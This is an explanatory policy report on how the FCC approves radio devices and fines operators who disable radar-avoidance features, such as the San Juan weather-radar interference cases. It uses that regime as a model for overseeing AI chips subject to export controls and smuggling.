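# The FCC's equipment authorisation model and the oversight of AI hardware that buyers can modify

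## Why compare AI chips with radio transmitters?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the United States agency that regulates communication by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable. It approves devices that give off radio energy before anyone imports or sells them, under a system called equipment authorisation. Owners can later change an approved device's settings, software or antenna in ways that break the rules, so the FCC also sends field agents to find such devices and can fine the people who operate them.

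AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, raise a similar administrative problem. The US government restricts who abroad may buy the most powerful ones, but a buyer can move, resell or reconfigure a chip after it arrives. Policymakers have begun to debate what a chip should contain when it leaves the factory and how to check on it later. The FCC has long dealt with both questions for radios, and its present approval procedures date back to 1974.

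### Two cases

In San Juan, Puerto Rico, the Federal Aviation Administration runs a weather radar that detects wind shear, an abrupt change in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. The radar shares its frequencies with outdoor radios, similar to household Wi-Fi access points, that small internet providers use to carry broadband from rooftop to rooftop. To make this sharing possible, the radios must have dynamic frequency selection (DFS), which monitors the channel for radar and moves the radio to another channel if it detects any. On 6 November 2018, FCC staff observed that a provider trading as Boom Solutions was running two such radios with DFS disabled. The radios interfered with the airport's radar, and the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2020) imposed a $25,000 fine on the company.

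When the FCC first proposed the fine, along with equal fines for two other providers, it wrote that the companies had "apparently misconfigured the devices by turning off a required feature" (quoted in AIN's *FCC Fines Companies for FAA Wx Radar Interference*, 2019).

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the second case, a reported smuggling operation involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler set up a Malaysian shell company, which bought the chips from a reseller. The smuggler first put the chips in a data centre in Malaysia, so that any inspectors would find them where they were supposed to be, and then sent them on to China, despite US rules against doing so. The scheme changed who held the chips and where they were, but did not require any change to the chips themselves.

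CNAS's Malaysian example is a single report, which would be thin support for a general worry, but prosecutors have since alleged much the same thing on a larger scale. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three men with diverting AI servers to China without a licence. It alleged that they had executives of a Southeast Asian company order the servers as if for that company. Fortune (2026) put the value of the chips at about $2.5 billion and identified one of the accused as a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, which prosecutors have not accused. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports five such US prosecutions by December, with allegations that included relabelled goods and companies that only looked legitimate.

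Some routes may begin inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (November 2026) relayed a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The first sale in such a chain is domestic, and a check on the original buyer would show only an American company.

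Boom Solutions modified its radios in place, whereas the Malaysian buyer moved chips it had not altered. (Buyers can also reconfigure chips, as a later section discusses.) In both cases, though, official permission was based on the device as it left the factory or the seller, and the harm depended on what its owner did next.

### Spectrum, transmitters and interference

Radio waves differ in frequency, the number of times the wave repeats each second. The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies usable for radio. A transmitter emits energy at a chosen frequency, and a receiver tuned to that frequency picks it up. If two nearby transmitters use the same frequency at the same time, the receiver may be unable to separate their signals. This is called interference, and it can make a video call stutter or hide a storm on a radar display.

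The FCC's legal threshold is harmful interference, rather than any interference at all. *TDWR and U-NII Devices* (2012), which the FCC wrote for makers and operators of outdoor broadband radios, defines this as energy that endangers a radio navigation or other safety service, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a radio communications service. (TDWR refers to airport weather radars, and U-NII to a family of radios that includes Wi-Fi equipment.)

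A broadcaster normally holds a licence to transmit on particular frequencies, but the owner of a Wi-Fi router does not. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2011), a penalty notice to another San Juan provider, Ayustar, explains the conditions for this exemption. A low-power device may operate without an individual licence as long as it stays within set emission levels, causes no harmful interference to licensed services, and accepts any interference they cause. An operator who breaks these conditions loses the exemption and is, in law, transmitting without a licence.

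Congress gave the FCC authority over the "interference potential" of devices that can emit radio energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023). That covers far more than what people think of as radios, because electronic circuits leak some radio energy as they work. In ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule*, Chan, an FCC official, says the authorisation requirement covers virtually all electronic devices. The FCC's stated purposes in *Equipment Authorization Procedures* (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) include the "efficient use of the radio spectrum". Approval has an economic aim as well as a safety one, because more devices can share the same frequencies if they behave predictably.

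Firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware, makes approval fragile. In many modern radios it sets the frequency, the power and whether dynamic frequency selection (DFS) is on. A person with access to those settings can make a radio operate outside its approved limits without opening the case.

### AI chips, compute and export controls

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. To train a model, a developer passes data through it and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its output. The biggest training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the work of training, but a service with millions of users also needs a great many chips.

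Both activities consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that can do a huge number of these calculations at once. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. The US company Nvidia is the leading supplier, and its H200 and B200 are the chips Fortune named in the March 2026 case. The processing capacity of such chips is usually called compute.

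An AI chip does the same arithmetic whatever the model is for. A cluster that trains a customer service model could train one that helps with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons, two uses that CNAS lists among policymakers' fears. An inspector who examined a chip on its own would learn how fast it is but very little about whether it will do harm. This is partly true of a radio too, because its effect on a radar depends on how near the radar is, but a laboratory can at least measure what the radio emits.

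Export controls are government rules that ban shipping certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on chips. It imposed broad restrictions on AI chip exports to China in October 2022, tightened them in October 2023 and had widened them again by the end of 2024, when CNAS published its paper. Policy has since both loosened and tightened. By August 2026 the government had relaxed its limits on sales to China, though illegal exports apparently continued (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). EconoTimes reported on 1 December that Commerce would require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five countries.

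The United States has no general system for approving AI chips before sale, and export control is the government's main means of regulating them. A server containing AI chips falls under the FCC's rules, like other electronic products, but FCC approval concerns the radio energy the server leaks, not what it computes.

### Product rules and use rules

Governments can regulate a risky device through product rules and use rules. Product rules bind the people who design, make, import or sell the device, and cover what it must contain, what it must be unable to do and which tests it must pass. Use rules bind the people who have the device, and cover who may operate it, where, at what settings and for what purpose. For example, a car manufacturer must fit brakes that meet a standard, and a driver must keep to the speed limit.

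Radio regulation places duties on both manufacturers and users, and the FCC kept the two separate in its 2012 notice. Manufacturers of radios for the shared bands had to build in radar detection, and could not supply software settings that let users disable it. Users had to install and configure the radios properly and take special precautions within 35 kilometres of an airport weather radar. They also had to stop transmitting immediately if harmful interference occurred, even if the radio was certified and every setting was correct. The FCC still makes similar distinctions. Its proposals attached to a 2026 order cover the import of devices, their marketing and their operation before authorisation under separate headings.

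Ayustar's radio illustrates why a regulator might want both. It was a Motorola unit certified only for 5745 to 5805 MHz, and it lawfully lacked DFS, which the rules do not require in that band. FCC agents traced a signal on 5626 MHz, inside the radar's band, to the rooftop where the unit was installed. Ayustar denied choosing that frequency on purpose. When it moved the radio to 5748 MHz, the interference with the radar stopped. The radio was legitimate at one frequency and a danger to aircraft at another, and no test before sale could have shown which frequency it would later use.

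Product rules apply to manufacturers, who are far fewer than owners, so one check at the factory can prevent the same fault in every unit. These rules also set a reference point. The FCC's position in 2012 was that equipment is "no longer certified" once someone configures it to defeat DFS, which would mean little if nobody had first recorded the certified configuration. Product rules cannot anticipate every place a device will go or everything its owner will try. Use rules can cover those things, but usually only after the harm has begun, and only if someone can find the person responsible.

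Neither kind is always enough on its own. A radio locked so firmly that no owner could alter it may still interfere with a radar its designers did not know about, and the lock also prevents harmless changes. Free sale with heavy penalties for misuse can work where violations are easy to detect and quick to correct. Radio interference sometimes meets that test, as Ayustar's did, but detection can be slow. The *2020 May Enforcement Monitor* (2020), a newsletter from the law firm Pillsbury, describes a provider that assured the FCC in 2018 that all its equipment conformed. A year later, the FCC traced continuing radar interference to radios with DFS disabled.

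Export control fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is concerned with use but has in practice become a rule about the product. When a chip ships, the government asks who will hold it, in which country, and for what purpose, but it has few ways to find out later whether the answers are still true. CNAS wrote in 2024 that exporters and officials had "no reliable means" of knowing who possessed AI chips after export. As a result, it said, licensing applied to every chip above certain performance levels, whatever the buyer meant to do with it.

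CNAS thinks this serves nobody well. Harmless buyers carry the burden of licensing, while smugglers can get round it cheaply. Exporters check customers against the Entity List, Commerce's roster of blacklisted organisations. A new shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but exposing it and adding it to the list can take years. More inspections would help, but the Malaysian smuggler had prepared for one, and an inspection shows only where the chips are that day. The Chip Security Act targets this gap, and the gap is the strongest reason to look at how another agency keeps track of devices it has already approved.

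### Earlier comparisons

Few published works directly compare the FCC's system with the oversight of AI chips. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* comes fairly close, since it treats the tracking and licensing of AI hardware as one part of a possible federal regime. CNAS looks for precedents in security hardware. Its favourable examples include the iPhone's security module and the chips that some video games use to prevent cheating. As a cautionary example, it cites the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency encryption device with a built-in back door for government officials.

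Much of the comparison is therefore inference. The following sections name their sources for facts about radio law, chip policy and particular cases. Where they apply a lesson from one field to the other without a source, the inference is the author's own and is marked by phrases such as "by analogy" or "this suggests".

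## How does the FCC approve a radio before it is sold?

When Congress created the FCC in 1934, it aimed the central radio prohibition at people who operate transmitters. Under section 301 of the Communications Act, which is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, no person may "use or operate any apparatus" that transmits by radio except under the Act's terms and with a licence. Building or selling a faulty device did not break that rule, so if a manufacturer sold thousands of them, the FCC could use section 301 against each owner who switched one on but not against the manufacturer.

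The U.S. House of Representatives' *Regulation of devices capable of causing radio interference* (1968) records a hearing on 6 February 1968 about two bills "to give" the FCC authority over the manufacture, import, sale, shipment or use of interfering devices. The wording implies that the drafters thought the agency lacked this authority. One of the bills became law on 5 July as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 90-379* (1968). It added section 302 to the 1934 Act. That section lets the FCC make "reasonable regulations" about interference and forbids anyone to make, import, sell, ship or use a device that breaks them.

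Section 302 also covers devices other than transmitters if they are "capable of emitting radio frequency energy" strongly enough to cause harmful interference. This gives the FCC its authority over ordinary electronics such as computers.

Congress exempted some devices, including those a public utility makes for its own use, those for the federal government (which follows its own standards) and those made solely for export. AI chips are treated the opposite way, since the government controls them mainly when they are exported.

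In 1992, some radio scanners could pick up other people's mobile phone calls. Congress used the approval system to stop this, telling the FCC to refuse authorisation to any scanner that could receive the cellular frequencies or was capable of "readily being altered by the user" to receive them. A year after the FCC's rules took effect, it became illegal to manufacture such scanners in the United States or import them for use there. Under the alteration rule, approval depended on what an owner could turn the device into, and Congress left the FCC to define how easy an alteration had to be to count.

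### From laboratory to FCC ID

Private laboratories, rather than FCC staff, test most radios, and outside organisations called telecommunication certification bodies decide whether a device passes. The FCC set up this arrangement in 1998 so that it could "redirect resources toward enforcement of the rules", a phrase it repeats in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order of 30 April with further proposals attached.

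A company that wants to sell a new home Wi-Fi router must first get it certified, because the router is designed to transmit radio signals. Certification is the stricter of the two approval routes in the FCC's *Approval Guide*. The company sends a sample to a laboratory that the FCC recognises. To be recognised, the laboratory must be accredited, meaning that an outside assessor has checked its competence against an international standard. An assessor must repeat the check at least every two years. The laboratory measures the router and writes a report.

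The company also registers with the FCC and obtains a grantee code, a short identifier that it keeps for all later approvals. It then sends an application, including the test report, to a certification body. The company must sign a statement that everything in the application is true to the best of its knowledge. According to the 2026 order, even an unintentional false statement can break the rules if the applicant had no reasonable basis for it. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum civil penalty against Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras, for false certifications of this kind.

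The certification body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the router. It may not contract out the review. When the FCC issued the order, there were 39 such bodies, 23 in the United States and 16 in seven other countries that have agreements with it. If the router passes, the body uploads the supporting material to an FCC database and issues a grant there. Everything the FCC has not agreed to keep confidential then becomes public, so anyone can look up what the laboratory found.

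The grant covers a model, and the company promises that each unit it sells will match the one the laboratory measured. The grant can limit how the device operates. The current regulations, in eCFR's *Title 47* (2026), include a procedure for revoking a grant. The company must keep its records, give customers compliance information and mark the router with an FCC ID, which joins the grantee code to a product code. Some later design changes need a new filing. Equipment on the Covered List, the FCC's list of products judged a national security risk, cannot get a grant.

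An FCC ID lets a buyer or an inspector find the file on a device, but only if they can see the ID. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order of 22 July, requires online marketplaces to list the FCC IDs of certified devices, according to LexBlog's *FCC tightens rules for covered entities components* (2026).

One firm or person, called the responsible party, is legally answerable for the device's compliance throughout the process. For a certified router, this is typically the manufacturer. The laboratory that tests the product and the certification body that approves it do not take over that duty. Both can lose FCC recognition for bad work, however, and a laboratory that submits false results may break the FCC's rule on truthful statements.

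Certification bodies must also test samples of the products they have approved, in numbers set by FCC guidance, to check that what is on sale still matches what the laboratory tested. A certification body may get its sample directly from the company that holds the grant, so a dishonest company could choose one that will pass. Some companies do not cooperate in supplying samples. Certification bodies were also unsure whether they had to sample five per cent of a year's grants within that same calendar year, which is hard to plan because the total is not known until December. In April 2026 the FCC told its engineering office to rewrite the guidance, publish significant failures and set up a confidential channel for people in the industry to report suspected violations.

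The FCC also asked whether to bar a certification body from reviewing tests by a laboratory with the same owner, but it left the question open. A single corporate group can therefore still test a device and approve it.

### What the laboratory measures

The regulations contain a short general list of measurements, which applies directly to licensed transmitters. Part 15, the portion of the FCC's rules that covers unlicensed equipment such as routers, sets similar tests of its own. The main ones are these:

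- Power output is how strongly the device transmits. More power carries further and can drown out more distant users.
- Occupied bandwidth is the width of the slice of spectrum that the signal takes up.
- Spurious emissions are energy that escapes at frequencies the device has no business using. The general list has one measurement at the antenna connection and another for what radiates from the device itself.
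- Frequency stability is how well a transmitter holds its frequency when, for example, the temperature or the supply voltage changes.

The limits are numbers that a laboratory can check. In the 2.4 GHz band, a router using ordinary Wi-Fi signals may feed no more than one watt to its antenna. Its emissions outside the band must generally be at least 100 times weaker than its strongest signal inside, with both measured over equally narrow slices of spectrum. The laboratory also times dynamic frequency selection (DFS). It sends simulated radar pulses to the router, which must clear the channel within ten seconds.

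Approval also requires phones and other devices used near the body to meet limits on human exposure to radio energy, and handsets to work with hearing aids. There are test methods for both requirements.

Two competent laboratories that measure the same router should get nearly the same result. This is a large part of why the FCC can leave decisions to dozens of organisations it does not run, since anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test. The tester does not need to know who will buy the router or how they will use it. An applicant can check its design against the limits before it pays for a formal test, and there is little for the applicant and the certification body to dispute.

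The FCC takes back some of the work it delegates when test methods for a new technology are not yet mature, because a laboratory cannot yet give a clear yes or no. A certification body must then ask the FCC for guidance before it approves a device, and FCC engineers examine the results themselves. The 2026 order estimates in one place that a typical review takes two to six weeks, but says in another that the queue can take "several months". Its figures for the 2025 workload also vary, from 1,202 items processed to about 3,369 applications reviewed.

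By analogy, approval before sale would suit features of an AI chip that a laboratory could test, such as whether the chip rejects altered firmware or answers a location request correctly. But a laboratory cannot tell from testing a chip how it will be used. A rule that required laboratories to judge future use would be much more like the FCC's slow guidance process, in which experts decide case by case, than like ordinary router approval.

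### Devices the maker vouches for

Makers of many electronic products use the supplier's declaration of conformity instead of going to a certification body. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) created this procedure by merging two older forms of self-approval. The product still needs testing, but the maker may use a laboratory that the FCC has not recognised, provided the laboratory keeps records of its facilities and measurements. The responsible party, which under this route must be in the United States, then warrants that every unit complies. It keeps the paperwork, supplies a compliance statement with the product, and sends nothing to the FCC unless the agency asks.

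The declaration is for equipment that poses less risk of interference, mostly equipment that emits radio energy by accident. Computers are the main example. Their circuits run on very fast timing signals, and their wires and circuit boards can radiate energy like small antennas. Part 15 calls such a product a digital device if its timing signals exceed 9,000 cycles a second, and modern processors run at billions.

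Servers and graphics cards fall under this heading. Part 15 divides digital devices into Class A, for commercial and industrial settings, and Class B, for homes. Class B limits are tighter, because a computer at home is more likely to sit near a neighbour's television or radio. A server sold for data centres is normally a Class A device, and its maker uses the declaration. For a home computer or its accessories, the maker may use either the declaration or certification. A graphics card usually counts as a peripheral, because the Part 15 definition includes plug-in circuit boards that increase a machine's processing speed. An AI accelerator on a plug-in card fits that definition equally well. A processor mounted permanently inside a server generally gets no separate approval, and the server's maker tests the complete machine. Any Wi-Fi transmitter in the server, however, needs certification.

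The FCC therefore allows the most powerful AI hardware to be sold in the US on the maker's own assurance about stray emissions. No certification body reviews the hardware, and the FCC's database holds no grant for it. The FCC may be the natural model for overseeing AI chips, but its stricter procedure, with outside review and a public file for each product, does not currently cover data centre hardware. Proposals to build chip oversight on the FCC's existing system would require extending that procedure, and section 302 would not obviously support an extension to anything except interference.

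Self-declaration saves a lot of money and time, and it is reasonable when the worst likely result is minor radio interference. Its weakness is that the company profiting from the sale may be the only one that has looked at the evidence. Sporton, a testing company, asked the FCC to set out legal liability for firms that break the declaration rules. The FCC had also asked whether accredited laboratories should have to test declared products. In April 2026 it decided not to require this for the time being but kept the question open, and in July it proposed other ways to tighten the procedure, as LexBlog reports.

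A company on the Covered List may no longer use the declaration for its products, according to the rule text that CustomsMobile reproduces. Any other maker may choose certification for a product that needs only a declaration, if it wants the extra assurance.

### Who may run the tests

Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent, but the FCC notes that accreditors do not consider whether it can be trusted with confidential information or whether a foreign government could pressure its staff. This mattered less for most of the programme's history, because the programme was open only to laboratories in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement, under which each country accepts test results from the other's laboratories. In 2014 the FCC created a way for laboratories in other countries to take part. It has since recognised hundreds of them, though it now describes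 its rules as ambiguous on whether it should have.

Device testing moved closer to the factories. In 2024, laboratories in the United States tested 3.6 per cent of the devices that received FCC IDs, and laboratories in countries with recognition agreements tested another 12.5 per cent. Laboratories in China tested most of the rest. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr put the Chinese share at 82 per cent for 2025 and the American share at about 4 per cent, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

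The FCC's first response, in rules adopted in May 2025, was to bar laboratories and certification bodies owned or directed by parties the government distrusts, including foreign adversary governments, companies on the Covered List and companies on several other federal blacklists (FCC, 2025). A 10 per cent stake held by such a party disqualifies a laboratory, and laboratories must report any stake of 5 per cent or more. The agency began enforcing the rules in September 2025 and had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories by the end of April 2026, according to an FCC (2026) news release. Privately owned Chinese laboratories could continue testing.

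The next measure concerned location, and its legal status changed during 2026. The order of 30 April was partly final. It gave a faster queue, for products that need FCC guidance, to companies that use laboratories in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements, and it required laboratories to disclose where their testing staff work. The exclusion of laboratories in all other countries was only a proposal at that stage. The FCC's Federal Register notice of the same title (2026) asked for comments on it, along with softer alternatives such as a longer wait or a $20,000 fee for each application that relied on one of those laboratories. (The fee for a new grantee code is $35.)

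The exclusion became final on 29 October 2026. The commissioners approved it unanimously, according to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026). It covers laboratories and certification bodies in countries that deny equal treatment to American ones. The Express Tribune gives its effective date as December 2028.

The FCC's strongest reason for excluding these laboratories is enforcement. It can compel a laboratory in the United States to answer questions, and it says that foreign firms have used the slow international procedure for serving legal papers to escape penalties for repeated violations. Carr also argues that laboratories see confidential designs months before a product goes on sale and could steal them or let insecure equipment through. That is plausible, and the Justice Department's national security lawyers have warned of the same thing. But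 the example in the April order is weak because it involves no laboratory. It describes how quickly Huawei and other Chinese phone makers imitated the iPhone X after its release.

Several companies and trade groups had proposed closer oversight instead of bans based on country. SGS, which runs laboratories, suggested that the FCC choose which approvals to audit and deal with the companies directly. The Consumer Technology Association wanted the FCC to investigate any certification body that approved products without proper tests. Both ideas would catch bad testing wherever it happened, but neither would do much about a laboratory that tested honestly and passed designs to a rival. AI chips would carry the same risk, since testing them before sale would give the tester access to unreleased designs.

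How much the exclusion disrupts testing depends on how quickly other laboratories can grow. Those in the United States and in countries with recognition agreements handled about 16 per cent of devices in 2024. To test every device at that year's volume, they would need to expand roughly sixfold by the end of 2028. The FCC acknowledged in April that removing laboratories had already reduced the supply of testing. Some of the work could go to Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia and other countries whose signed trade agreements with the United States by then included reciprocal testing terms. Laboratories there would be much closer to the factories.

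## How does the FCC find and stop illegal use?

Approval before sale is based on laboratory tests of a sample radio. The FCC learns what owners do with their radios afterwards mainly from people who report interference, and it then sends field agents to trace the source.

### From complaint to fine

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014) describes a 2013 case in San Juan that went through nearly every step. On 6 November an agent told the owner of CMARR, a local company with radios on several roofs, that one of them was interfering with the airport's weather radar and had to stop. The radio was transmitting on 5610 MHz, the radar's frequency. A week later the FAA complained again and gave the direction the interference was coming from. The agent found a signal on 5610 MHz from that direction and traced it to the roof of a car parts shop less than 15 kilometres from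 the radar.

Direction-finding relies on antennas that receive best from one direction. An agent turns the antenna until the signal is strongest and notes the bearing. The agent then takes a second bearing from another location, and the two lines cross near the transmitter. The agent repeats this closer in until only one roof could hold the transmitter.

When the agent and CMARR's owner inspected the roof on 18 November, the signal had stopped. The owner said the company had retuned the radio minutes before the agent arrived at about 3.15 p.m. The FAA reported that the interference it had been receiving ended between 3.10 and 3.22 p.m., and the FCC treated the matching times as confirmation.

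Agents can also run this on/off test deliberately. During an inspection near Denver in January 2012, an internet provider called Directlink retuned a radio from 5630 to 5785 MHz. The FCC says an agent then phoned the FAA, which confirmed that the interference had stopped.

A radar display can show interference coming from the wrong direction. Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011), engineers at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, demonstrated this in *Case Study*. They placed a radio about five kilometres from a test radar in Oklahoma City and forced it to stay on the radar's frequency. The radio produced streaks on the display in several directions at once, some as much as 180 degrees away from its actual direction.

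After the inspection, the FCC may respond to a first offence with a verbal warning or a written notice of unlicensed operation. A notice of apparent liability is more serious. It sets out the facts and proposes a fine, and the recipient has 30 days to pay or argue for a smaller fine. If the argument fails, the FCC issues a forfeiture order, which makes the fine final. It can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department.

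The FCC calculates each fine from standard amounts. It proposed fining CMARR $10,000 for operating without authorisation and $7,000 for interference, then added $8,000 because the company had ignored a warning. A clean record or proof that the company cannot afford the fine can reduce it, but fixing the radio after the FCC has become involved does not.

Stopping the interference is much faster than punishing it. Directlink's radio was off the radar's frequency within two days of the agents' first measurements, but the forfeiture order came 25 months later.

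#### Why the FCC can fine without a warning

The law normally requires the FCC to warn a person who holds no FCC licence, and to fine them only if they do the same thing again. Directlink relied on this rule, but the FCC answered that it has an exception for activities that require a licence. A radio that breaks the conditions for unlicensed use needs a licence, so the FCC can fine a first offence.

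CommLawBlog's *FCC Works Its Will on the WISP* (2013) objected to this reasoning, calling it "specious and fundamentally unfair" to turn interference into a second offence of operating without a licence. It suggested that the FCC and Congress raise the penalties for interference instead. The objection is strongest where a properly configured radio interferes by bad luck, and weaker for Directlink, which was using a frequency the FCC had never approved for its radio.

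Direction-finding also works outside the radar bands. According to Pillsbury, agents traced voice transmissions to a man's rooftop antennas in April 2016 and found the radios in his home. New York police had taken him into custody for sending false messages on their frequencies.

### How the radar and DFS should work together

According to FAA figures quoted in *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010), wind shear contributed to at least 32 accidents and incidents that killed more than 600 people between 1964 and 1986. The FAA's terminal Doppler weather radars, introduced in 1993, measure gusts and wind shear around 45 major airports, using frequencies between 5600 and 5650 MHz.

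A weather radar sends out short pulses and measures the echoes from rain and other airborne particles. The echoes are often weaker than the electrical noise in the radar's own receiver, but the radar can still detect them by combining about 30 to 50 in a row. Radars can generally filter out interference only if it is present for less than about 3 per cent of the time, but an outdoor broadband radio transmits for 40 per cent of the time or more. The interference blacks out a wedge of the display that points away from the airport.

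The FCC opened the surrounding frequencies to unlicensed radios in 2003, on condition that the radios used DFS to avoid radar. Government agencies and manufacturers tested prototypes for three years. The FCC finalised the rules in March 2006 and certified the first device that August.

A radio must check a channel for 60 seconds before using it, and after detecting a radar it must stay off that channel for at least 30 minutes. The detection threshold is less than a billionth of a watt.

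### What engineers found from 2009

In early 2009 the FAA noticed interference at several of its radars, including the one in San Juan. NTIA engineers spent two weeks there that March. They took the radar's receiver apart to measure the interference at each stage and found that it came from ten directions. One led to a cruise ship, and the other nine led to unlicensed broadband radios on tall buildings and hilltop towers.

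The engineers ruled out the obvious explanation, that the radios could not pick up the radar. At three rooftop sites, the radar's signal was between 47 and 60 decibels (dB) above the detection threshold. Every 10 dB is a tenfold increase in power, so the weakest of these signals was about 50,000 times as strong as it needed to be.

On a San Juan roof, one manufacturer's radio spent 60 seconds checking for radar, found none, and began transmitting on the radar's frequency. It detected the radar after three minutes in one trial and five in another. With its antenna facing away from the radar, it failed to detect it in 15 minutes. But an apparently identical unit immediately detected the artificial pulses that the FCC used for certification.

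Laboratory tests that the engineers ran later in 2009 explained much of the difference. This manufacturer's radio detected the certification signal every time and missed every imitation of the real radar. The certification signal had a single fixed interval between pulses, while the real radar used more than 20 different intervals. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2012) describes a replacement test that the FCC, NTIA and industry designed together. It used varied and partly random intervals, so a maker could no longer pass by recognising one pattern. By analogy, a security test for AI chips would need to vary in the same way.

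Two other faults involved changes after approval. One certified radio missed every radar signal in the laboratory, apparently because its firmware was newer than the version the FCC had examined. An update from the manufacturer fixed it. Another radio let its owner set the share of time it spent transmitting rather than receiving. It detected all the test signals at 45 per cent transmitting, the setting used for certification, but only 40 per cent of them at the 75 per cent setting its user manual suggested. The pass mark was 60 per cent.

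One radio in San Juan broke the rules by letting users switch off dynamic frequency selection (DFS), but it also failed to detect radar when DFS was on. Its casing had no FCC ID.

An owner could therefore cause interference by disabling DFS or by relying on a DFS feature that did not work. The engineers reported that only a minority of DFS devices caused interference. But according to CommLawBlog's *Use of unlicensed transmitter on non-certified frequency brings fine*, some radars suffered interference even from compliant radios, and the FCC at first worked with providers instead of fining them.

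### The fines

The cooperative phase ended after a joint memorandum from two FCC offices in July 2010 failed to stop the FAA's complaints. In 2011 the FCC's Enforcement Bureau decided to propose fines for first violations. (It also reached settlements with equipment makers, which Marcus Spectrum's *U-NII/Weather Radar Interference Update* discusses.)

At least 17 cases against operators followed between 2011 and 2020. In 13 of them, both the proposed and the final amount are on record:

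| Operator | Proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utah Broadband | $25,000 (2011) | Paid |
| AT&T | $25,000 (2011) | $25,000 |
| Rapidwave | $25,000 (2011) | $20,000 |
| Ayustar | $25,000 (2011) | Settled for $6,000 |
| Insight Consulting Group | $17,000 (2011) | $16,000 |
| Sling Broadband | $20,000 (2011) | $20,000 |
| Argos Net | $25,000 (2012) | $20,000, later cut to $12,000 |
| VPNet | $15,000 (2012) | Settled for $9,000 |
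| Skybeam | $15,000 (2012) | $12,000 |
| Directlink | $25,000 (2013) | $20,000 |
| Towerstream | $202,000 (2013) | Settled in 2016 |
| WinPR | $25,000 (2019) | $25,000 |
| Boom Solutions | $25,000 (2019) | $25,000 |

The other four were CMARR, Integra Wireless, Caribbean Network Solutions and a provider that the FCC proposed to fine in May 2020. Integra Wireless appears with Boom Solutions and WinPR in a list of proposed fines from the FCC (2019). Caribbean Network Solutions' fine was about $9,000, based on the combined total in News is my Business' *FCC issues $34K in fines against 2 local co.'s*. The FCC proposed $25,000 for each of the other three.

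AT&T said its radio, on the roof of a San Juan apartment building, was operating in its approved band. But agents measured the signal directly in front of the radio and found it on 5605 MHz, as TV Technology's *FCC Fines AT&T $25,000 for Errant Broadband Transmitter* reports. When the radio stopped transmitting on that frequency, the radar interference decreased but apparently did not end, probably because Ayustar's radio, on the same roof, was also interfering with the radar that day, 8 December 2010.

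In September 2011, FCC agents traced interference at Denver's airport radar to Skybeam. The company moved its radio to a new frequency, but this broke another rule because the frequency was outside the radio's approved range. Skybeam argued that it had switched the radio off the day after agents contacted it, and that the radio could not use the frequency the FCC named. TV Technology's *FCC Cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz Radar Interference* reports that the FCC accepted only Skybeam's argument that it had a clean record, and cut the fine to $12,000.

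Towerstream's penalty was unusually large, at $202,000 in total. The FCC charged it with running seven radios without a licence at sites in Miami and New York, and with causing interference with six of them. The penalty was the maximum of $16,000 for each of twelve violations and $10,000 for the thirteenth. Halm (2013), in *FCC Increases Penalties for Alleged Interference Arising from Use of Wireless Devices*, wrote that after several warnings the company had assured the FCC that it had solved the problem.

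Towerstream settled in 2016, but accounts of the terms differ. CommLawBlog's *FCC Works Its Will on the WISP, Part II* (2016) reports a payment of $40,000, with the remaining $162,000 due only if the company broke the agreement. The online summary of the FCC's *Towerstream Corporation* reports $25,000, with $202,000 suspended. Either way, the company paid at most a fifth of the amount originally proposed, but a repeat offence would have cost it far more.

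#### What recurred

- In at least ten of the 17 cases the radio had no DFS, or the operator had not enabled it or had turned it off.
- At least five operators used radios on frequencies for which the FCC had not approved them. CMARR and Directlink had the same model, the Ubiquiti Rocket M5. According to its data sheet, the hardware could tune from 5470 to 5825 MHz, but only the range above 5745 MHz was for use in the United States, and the installer was responsible for following local rules.
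- San Juan appears in at least seven cases, over roughly a decade.
- At least six operators had already received a warning or an earlier penalty. Flick, Kessler and Wood (2020), in *FCC Enforcement Monitor ~ May 2020*, report that in the May 2020 case the FCC added $5,000 for the provider's false assurance that its equipment complied and its failure to fix the problem.

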